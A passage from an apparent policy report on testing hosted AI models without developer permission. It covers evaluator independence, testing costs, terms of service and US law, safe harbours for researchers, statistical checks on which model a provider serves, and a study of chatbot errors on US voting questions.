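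The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

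The public record doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI could have had good grounds to dismiss people who mishandled confidential material, even if it fully supported METR's investigation. Neither side's account shows that OpenAI tried to change METR's findings, and METR had published its report weeks earlier. But if employees believe they could lose their jobs over how they speak to an evaluator, they may tell the next one less. A customer who tests a public model doesn't rely on what employees say, but could hardly have investigated the break-in, which required information from inside the company.

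### Ties that remain after buying access

Buying access to a model doesn't make an organisation independent if it also wants the developer's cooperation, as the US and UK government institutes do. An evaluator that hopes to see a company's next model early has a reason to write tactfully about its current one. The case for buying access is therefore strongest for testers who never seek special access, such as a newspaper that checks chatbots with ordinary accounts.

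Free usage also ties testers to developers. METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens from them (tokens are the units of text by which providers measure and charge for usage). OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give credits to outside researchers. Adan and colleagues found that both programmes give credits for particular projects and require researchers to apply again for more. None of the commercial programmes they examined had published its rules on what recipients may publish. A researcher who relies on credits has in effect asked the company for help, even if the test uses the same API that any customer can buy. A researcher who could afford to pay if the credits stopped depends less on the company.

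Testers who pay for access can also lose it if the provider suspends their accounts. The risk is smaller if another company hosts the same model, and smaller still if the tester has the weights. If a closed model has only one provider, losing an account could end a study as surely as losing a cooperative agreement.

Personal ties to a developer can survive any change in how testers get access, since a former employee who buys an API key still has the same friends and career prospects. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out that METR's chief executive previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that senior staff at the UK institute came from the same companies. A commenter answered that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in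 either direction.

The tester may also have its own interests. A firm that sells protection against AI attacks might benefit from an alarming result, and a campaign group might publish only the answers that support its cause. Rival developers can buy access as easily as anyone else, and a government institute may test models from a country its government regards as a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues warn about capture by ideology as well as by industry. Since no developer reviews the work, a careless or biased tester may also publish an error more easily.

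Readers can guard against a tester's bias to some extent if testers publish their questions, settings and answers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends stating which risks or benefits a test is meant to examine, so that readers can judge whether its design suits that purpose. These steps apply whether or not the developer gave permission. They won't remove the bias, but they make it easier for someone with different interests to check the work.

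### What testing costs and who pays

The model's answers can be the cheapest part of a small study. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens, and each question and answer together use 1,000, the 2,400 prompts in the voting study by de la Fuente and colleagues would cost about $24, and the MIT team's 16 million answers would cost about $160,000. Actual prices vary widely, and web search or long reasoning would add to the cost. Tests that let a model work as an agent for hours can use far more tokens per task.

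Skilled workers, such as the seven analysts in the voting study, can easily cost more than the models' answers. The South African universities worked without outside funding but relied on volunteers to label tweets, and this reliance limited how far they could expand. Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours of processor time for its speech study, but its team had to prepare 270 hours of training audio.

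Testing more models or languages multiplies the cost. AfroBench, another Masakhane project, tests models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages, and it has a smaller version designed so that others could afford to run it. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that the same amount of useful output often costs more in less widely used languages. Providers also set their prices in US dollars, so a testing group elsewhere can afford less when its currency falls.

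People who test models without developer permission can pay for their work themselves, seek donations or work for an organisation with its own income. Donations can be large. METR reported in an August 2026 update that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies but accepts money from foundations and government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Much of METR's work involves cooperation with developers, so the total doesn't show how much testing through public interfaces costs.

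Few groups have this much money, and grants run out. None of the twelve African projects had secured funding for a permanent testing operation with its own computers and staff. Adan and colleagues therefore recommend multi-year support for institutions instead of grants for individual projects. A group that can afford to test one model but not its successor has lost the freedom to repeat its work, even though no developer has stopped it.

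Evaluators can instead take payment from developers, but this creates the conflict of interest that buying their own access avoids. SecureBio asks for-profit firms to cover its costs in some cases and takes no money in others. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts payment that depends on the results. These rules remove the most direct incentive to favor the developer, though an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

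One proposal would separate funding from the choice of tester. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes donations as unpredictable and insufficient, and calls on the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A tester paid from the fund would depend less on any one company, but the industry would still supply the money. The tester's independence would also depend heavily on who chose the testers and whether a company could stop paying after a bad result.

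## Terms of service, law and protection for testers

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms and gets permission to use the service. A customer who tests a model "without permission" therefore lacks only a separate agreement about the test. The general terms may allow or forbid the test.

Breaking a company's terms is different from breaking the law. De la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots how to vote without any agreement with the developers, but that is ordinary use. Sending a jailbreak to a hosted model usually breaches the provider's contract. The provider can close the account and could in principle sue, but a breach of contract isn't in itself a crime. Logging in with someone else's password can be unauthorised access, which is a crime in many countries. Getting round a technical lock on copyrighted software can break copyright law, even if the tester was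 allowed to use the computer. A single test could raise more than one of these problems.

### What the current terms forbid

The main developers forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars jailbreaking and similar methods "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google allows adversarial prompting only within its own safety and bug testing programmes, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid consumers outside Europe to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its agreement for business and API customers contains the same ban.

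Anthropic's ban also covers "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Read literally, this could apply to an ordinary customer who sent Claude CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests, even without a jailbreak. CAISI avoided the problem with GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers.

Ordinary benchmarking is mostly safer. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's consumer terms ban it. But OpenAI forbids consumers from extracting answers automatically, so a researcher who used a script to put thousands of questions to the ChatGPT website would breach the terms. Sending the same questions through the API, which is meant for automated use, would not. The terms therefore make large tests hardest to run on the version that most people use.

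xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, dated May, went further and forbade them to use any tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. Someone who benchmarked its Grok model that month may have breached the contract by doing what benchmark groups do routinely. The company is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, no longer includes the list of restrictions or this clause. Customers must still follow a separate acceptable use policy, which the company can update.

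Anthropic forbids customers to open several accounts to avoid detection or get round guardrails, but a tester who used several accounts just to compare answers would probably not break this rule. Testers who want to stay anonymous can sign up without announcing a test, but they might have to explain it later, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service.

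Some terms restrict research by subject. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. OpenAI had to review and approve national security uses, but the researchers found no link for requesting approval. Anthropic barred systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out a good deal of social science. Google had spread its rules over several documents, so it was hard to tell which applied. Davidson and colleagues did not interview affected researchers, so their comparison does not show how often companies object to research that their terms could rule out.

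Companies also differ in how they enforce their terms. The table includes what Google tells Gemini users on a help page about its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

| Company | Grounds for action | What the customer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (consumers) | A breach, a legal duty, or use that could cause risk or harm to anyone | Possible loss of the account, with an appeal through customer support |
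| Anthropic | A suspected breach of the usage policy | A warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination |
| Google (Gemini) | A confirmed breach | A notice in the product or by email, with further consequences for repeated breaches |
| SpaceXSI (businesses) | A material breach, misuse, or a threat to the service or other customers | Usually at least two business days to fix the problem before suspension, but none in urgent or repeated cases |

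SpaceXSI can also block particular requests without notice, and can end any business customer's contract at 30 days' notice without giving a reason. If OpenAI closes a ChatGPT account by mistake, the customer may have little to claim, and for a tester the interrupted study could easily matter more than the money. Where the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

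### Suspensions and protections in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for protecting testers. It compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that none fully protected people who tested for harmful behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had partial safe harbours, which are promises to protect good-faith testers. Most such promises covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept sole discretion over whether someone had acted in good faith.

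People who lost an account often could do little to challenge the decision. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts the most. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

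This evidence doesn't show how common suspensions were, because the researchers drew on informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do safety research, and withheld most details to keep people anonymous. They described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But a rarely enforced rule can still deter a researcher who needs the same account for other work.

Many researchers chose Meta's Llama models partly because they could download the weights and had no account to lose. They were still bound by a licence. Longpre and colleagues point out that the Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. Meta could enforce the licence in court but could not disable a copy on someone else's computer.

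In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the researchers thought its scope was still unclear. Cohere already allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if testers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the researchers' summary for the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University.

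The bans on bypassing safeguards remain more than two years later. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms they studied would prohibit research on breaching guardrails, whatever its purpose. The larger changes since 2024 are a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt and a European promise not to retaliate against some evaluators.

### When testing could break US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. For testers, the main uncertainty is whether breaking a website's terms counts as exceeding authorised access.

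The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. His department allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access under the Act, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse parts they may enter. By that reasoning, a paying customer who sends a forbidden prompt is probably not hacking under the Act. But the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only technical barriers can.

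A tester who opens a second account after being banned and told by letter to stop would be in a weaker legal position than one who has only broken a rule. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop.

Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover tests for bias or false information. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws. She said the department's language had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

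Companies can also accuse testers of hacking when defending themselves in court. Longpre and colleagues report that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, and used the allegation to try to get the lawsuit dismissed.

Copyright law adds a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It can apply even if the person never copies the work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions. Security researchers have won one, and in 2023 a petitioner requested another for research on bias in generative AI.

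The Librarian refused that request in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. For example, a company could still close a tester's account. The refusal left testers without the clear protection they had asked for, though it did not make AI research illegal. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

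### Lawsuits over critical findings

A company that dislikes a test can also sue over what the tester published. Bose sued the publisher of Consumer Reports over a 1970 loudspeaker review, which said that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge decided that this was false, because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and that the magazine's engineer had known it was false. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for the publisher.

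The courts had treated Bose as a public figure, so the company had to prove that the magazine knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court found only an inaccurate choice of words. The same rule would probably protect someone who made an honest scoring mistake in a test of a well-known AI model. But the ruling came 14 years after the review, and few small testing groups could afford to defend a case for that long.

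A company that sues a critic for breach of contract doesn't have to show that the criticism was false. In 2023, the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised it for leaving hateful posts online. X accused the nonprofit of breaching the site's terms of service by scraping (collecting data from the site automatically) and of breaking a computer hacking law.

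A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against the nonprofit CCDH on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). At an earlier hearing, he had told X that it could recover lost advertising revenue only if the loss had been foreseeable when CCDH accepted the terms of service (MediaPost, *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*).

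X appealed. At a hearing, judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, appeared sceptical of its arguments. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

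A ruling against X would make it harder for companies to use their terms to recover the cost of bad publicity, but it wouldn't stop them from closing a critic's account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a digital rights group, argued more broadly to the appeals court that California law voids contract terms that discourage speech on matters of public interest. If the court agreed, AI testers could benefit directly, because California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms. But the result might not help them elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's terms sent disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou.

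### HackerOne's standard promise

A safe harbour can remove some of this uncertainty without a court ruling. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched one for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three promises.

- **Terms of service:** The company exempts good-faith research, "on a limited basis", from any terms that would interfere with it.
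- **Legal action:** It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical measures that protect the AI system.
- **Other people's lawsuits:** If someone else takes legal action, the company will make known that the research was in good faith, if the researcher asks and it has the information.

To qualify, researchers must design their work to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to promote the safety or security of the system or its users. Some conduct may disqualify them, such as withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data or copying the system to build a competitor. They should contact the company before doing anything that the policy doesn't address or that may not count as good faith.

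The promise on legal action deals with much of the risk under copyright and hacking law, at least from the company. But it covers only research reported to the company while its programme is active, so a journalist who publishes without reporting first may not qualify. It is also limited to systems that the company owns or controls. Someone who tests a model through another firm's service, as de la Fuente and colleagues did, might need a promise from that firm too. The company doesn't explicitly promise to keep the researcher's account open, though the exemption from its terms should help someone who appeals against a suspension.

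It isn't clear that any major AI developer has adopted the text. HackerOne named Anthropic among its customers in the launch announcement, but did not say that Anthropic or anyone else had adopted the AI safe harbour. Adopters can show a banner on their HackerOne profile, so a tester can check a particular company before starting.

CyberScoop reported that under Anthropic's disclosure policy for security flaws, researchers must do no more than they need to prove a flaw exists, and must not disclose it to anyone else without "notice" from the company. Anthropic wrote that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

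### What the EU code promises

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a stronger promise on retaliation. The code applies to companies that sign it, and its promises to evaluators are in the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to it, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants and may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing the findings, which presumably rules out closing an account in response.

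In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. Under that procedure, the company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless exceptional circumstances require longer, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

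The limit on delay is useful because it means a company can't hold back an awkward result indefinitely. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators whom companies have selected for free access. An ordinary customer who never applied could argue that the promise should cover them too, but can't safely rely on it.

### Telling testers from attackers

Companies have a good reason to restrict adversarial testing. They see only the requests and some account details, and an attacker could easily claim to be a researcher. Exempting everyone who makes that claim would protect attackers too. A company that left suspicious accounts open might fail to stop real harm.

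Longpre and colleagues answer this objection differently for lawsuits and for suspensions. Their legal safe harbour would protect only people who obeyed the law and disclosed flaws responsibly. A court could later examine whether they had done so, so an attacker would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. This seems persuasive, because the company could keep all its filters and would give up only the ability to sue people who had met those conditions. But its promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges, and in some places it is illegal to make a model produce certain images, even for a test.

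Suspensions are harder to address, because the provider often has to judge requests as they arrive. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or public bodies could approve researchers, give them traceable API keys and answer for any misuse. Davidson and colleagues propose a "Research Use" addition to companies' terms that would allow genuine research with ethical oversight. Either proposal would suit academics better than journalists or independent testers, who often have no institution to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge the danger that companies might choose partners that rarely criticise them.

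They also suggest an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, for researchers who lose their accounts. No one would need approval in advance, but a successful appeal could come too late for a study that depends on daily tests.

A provider could also block a dangerous answer without closing the account. Anthropic already tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken its rules. A block is often a useful result for someone testing safeguards. However, a determined attacker could keep trying until something got through, so a provider would still need to suspend some accounts.

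### Whether conditions bring permission back

A safe harbour has conditions, so a tester who relies on one gives up some independence from the developer. How much depends on who applies the conditions and when. Anthropic's rule on jailbreaking requires testers to get its authorisation first, which is ordinary permission. The discretion that Meta and Anthropic had in 2024 to judge a tester's good faith was not very different, since testers could start without asking but couldn't know how the company would later decide.

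A published rule that applies to everyone gives the company much less control over testing. Under the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose, testers would not have to apply for protection, and the company would not make the final decision on whether they had acted in good faith. Nor would it control which model they tested, what questions they asked or what they concluded. HackerOne's text is similar, though a company that adopts it can presumably end the programme.

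Disclosure rules still affect when testers can publish. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, because the company needs time to fix it, but less sense for wrong answers about how to vote, which voters need to know about quickly. If testers must wait 30 business days, or six weeks, one who reported such errors in late September might not be able to publish until after an election in early November.

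## Knowing which model was tested

Readers may learn little from even a careful test of a hosted model if nobody knows what the provider was serving at the time. The provider can change almost everything about the service while keeping the model name that customers see. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that most disclosed too little about model versions, or about the filters and other components around a model, for outsiders to reproduce research.

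### How one name can cover several products

The simplest change is an update. Many providers sell pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have had no practical way to check that they do. Moving a model to new chips or software can also slightly alter its answers, even if the weights stay the same.

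A provider can also send requests made under one model name to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it openly used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. The router failed for part of launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Someone who tested ChatGPT that day may have got a poor picture of what GPT-5 could do, even if the results fairly reflected what users saw.

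Companies that host other developers' models have a financial reason to serve a compressed copy, or a smaller model, under the original name. They may also switch to a lighter model when their servers are busy. A researcher who unknowingly tests one of these substitutes will publish its results under the wrong model's name.

A hidden system prompt can change how a product behaves even when the weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social media site X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI and one of its founders blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A tester who used Grok through the API would presumably have missed all three.

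Finally, a company can put safeguards in its app that its API lacks. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes standing instructions on political neutrality that apply to every conversation on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. Users who ask the app about voter registration, polling places or election dates also see a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. A tester who uses the API can't assume that either feature is present.

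### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the problem widely known in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first draft of their paper, the model's accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

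Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100 percent and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could do the mathematics. After trying numbers that weren't prime, they concluded that both versions were about equally bad and differed mainly in which answer they usually guessed. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, but Chen and colleagues hadn't checked whether the code inside was correct.

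Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers and found that accuracy still fell, from 84 percent to 51 percent. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The change mattered to anyone whose software depended on the old behaviour, but a different prompt might have recovered the lost accuracy. These versions of GPT-4 are now obsolete, but the objection still applies to any fixed set of questions. A lower score shows that a model's behaviour has changed, but testers can't show that it has lost an ability without seriously trying to draw that ability out.

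### Testing whether two models are the same

Testers can check statistically whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects one sample of answers from a trusted reference, such as weights downloaded from the developer and run locally, and another from the provider's endpoint, the address at which it serves the model. The tester then checks whether both samples could plausibly have come from the same source.

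Gao and colleagues compare how similar the answers are instead of looking for identical ones, because a model that picks its words partly at random rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from each source, with the same settings.
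3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character or token.
4. The tester averages these counts within each sample and between the two samples, and combines them into a distance:

   distance = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

5. The tester works out how large a distance chance alone could produce. One way is to pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

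Suppose that answers from the reference agree with each other at 10 positions on average, answers from the endpoint agree with each other at 12, and answers from different sources agree at only 8. The distance is 10 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 6. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles gave a distance of 6 or more, the tester would have good evidence that the models differ.

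Gao and colleagues tried their test in simulations where they knew how the models differed. It typically detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) 77 percent of the time. It detected the replacement of one model with another almost every time, except between some closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They allowed for two common levels of numerical precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They ran each test ten times and counted a difference only if at least half of the runs failed. Each test cost less than a dollar.

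They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that nobody shared the work with any of the providers before publication.

A failed test shows that the answers differ from those of the published weights, but it doesn't show why, or that they are worse. Answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5's did, but they also varied less than the original's, so a different sampling setting could be part of the reason. On programming tasks, endpoints whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was moderate. A benchmark group still has reason not to publish a score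 under Meta's name while any difference is unexplained.

### What substitution tests miss

Later researchers looked for ways a dishonest provider could escape detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, began by asking models to identify themselves. The models usually named their family and developer, but correctly gave their size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction telling a model that it was Llama, made by Meta, often made it say so.

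Cai and colleagues found that software trained to recognise a model's writing style also could not tell a compressed model from the original, doing no better than chance. In earlier work, such classifiers had told different models apart about 98 percent of the time.

Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test weakened as the share of substituted answers fell. If a provider sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model, the other nine answers are genuine, so the two samples look much more alike. They also found that, with smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20 percent of the time even when every answer came from the compressed copy, much less often than in the original simulations.

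A provider could also recognise the standard questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats resistance to this trick as a requirement for a good test. Its method, as *DiFR* (2025) explains it, takes one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a copy of the model the tester runs. If both are the same model, the provider's answer is equally likely to take any rank among the copy's answers. The method detected partial substitution better than the alternatives, but the tester needs the model's weights.

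By 2026 researchers were trying to measure what fraction of requests were sent to a model other than the one requested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates this fraction for gateways by asking models for random outputs and analyzing the replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) makes a similar estimate for relays, which resell access to other companies' models, by comparing them with reference endpoints.

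An honest provider can fail a test too. Two companies may run the same weights on different chips and software, so the models' answers may differ slightly. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a tester who compares an endpoint with a single reference set-up can mistake these differences for evidence of substitution. It therefore requires a method to raise false alarms no more than 10 percent of the time on each honest endpoint in its evaluation. That standard is sensible for research, but a tester would need stronger evidence than one failed test to accuse a company publicly.

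Closed models are harder to identify because outsiders have no weights to use as a reference. A tester can compare the outputs of a reseller's API with those of the developer's own API, but can't independently check which model the developer serves there. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware that can prove which software it is running, but the provider has to install it, so this solution again depends on a company's cooperation.

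### Watching for changes over time

Testers can find out whether a hosted model has changed without having its weights, by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones. It is hard to do this often enough. Chauvin and colleagues calculated that running Gao and colleagues' test every hour for a year would cost $146 per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

Chauvin and colleagues' own method would cost 14 cents. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Some APIs also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the token alone. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a provider processes many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore average them over repeated requests, then shuffle the results to judge whether a shift is larger than the usual variation. In laboratory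 tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

Researchers tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Their method works only on endpoints that return probabilities, and many of those serve open-weight models, so the result doesn't show that companies change open-weight models more often than closed ones. The method also can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new chips.

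*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) found that only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned token probabilities. Its method works without them, using prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. A slight change to the model can noticeably shift that split, so the tester only has to track how often each token appears. The paper tests the method on 131 endpoints and reports that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text.

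### The special Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

Sometimes the developer itself supplies a different model from the one it releases. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for the Maverick model on LMArena, which placed it second. LMArena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But the version on the leaderboard was different from the one people could download. It was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, as the company acknowledged in a note in the announcement.

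Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version wrote much longer answers with many more emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on and changed its rules. It then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but they measured a model that the public could not get. LMArena had let the developer supply the model to be tested. Consumer Reports avoids this problem by buying the products it tests from shops. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later reported that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. A company that can try many variants and publish only the best score will probably look better than it should, even if each test is fair. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. A leaderboard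 can prevent the first problem, in which a developer supplies a version the public cannot get, by ranking only models it has downloaded or bought itself.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

The difference between app and API became the subject of a public dispute shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For the study that NPR covered, Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. They collected 151,872 answers between 24 July and 20 October.

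The error rates come from a sample of the October answers. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline or go to the polls on the wrong day. Across all subjects, 5.1 percent of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

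Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors across all subjects. Among the voting questions that the researchers asked in both Spanish and English, 32 percent of the Spanish requests produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the English ones.

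Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the part of the test that used its API. This is plausible, because the banner and instructions Anthropic had described in April were for Claude.ai. Anthropic had also written that Claude needs web search to give up-to-date answers, so an API test without search could easily produce old deadlines.

But search was evidently on for at least some of the questions. Wedgewood Polls, a polling firm that first appeared in June, admitted in October that it had invented its data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found Wedgewood's figures in 147 of Claude's answers. Across all the services, most of the answers that repeated the figures cited polling websites. These answers were to questions about who was winning, though, and Claude may have searched less often when asked how to vote.

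The nonprofit replied that Claude's API and web responses were similar. If that is right, Anthropic's explanation can't account for most of the errors. The strength of that comparison depends on how many questions the testers compared, when they compared them, and whether the questions were about voting rules. The app's banner could also help even if the text was similar, since a voter who gets a wrong deadline next to a link to TurboVote is better off than one who gets only the wrong deadline. The most useful evidence would be answers to the same voting questions, collected through both the API and the app on the same day, with a screenshot of the app.

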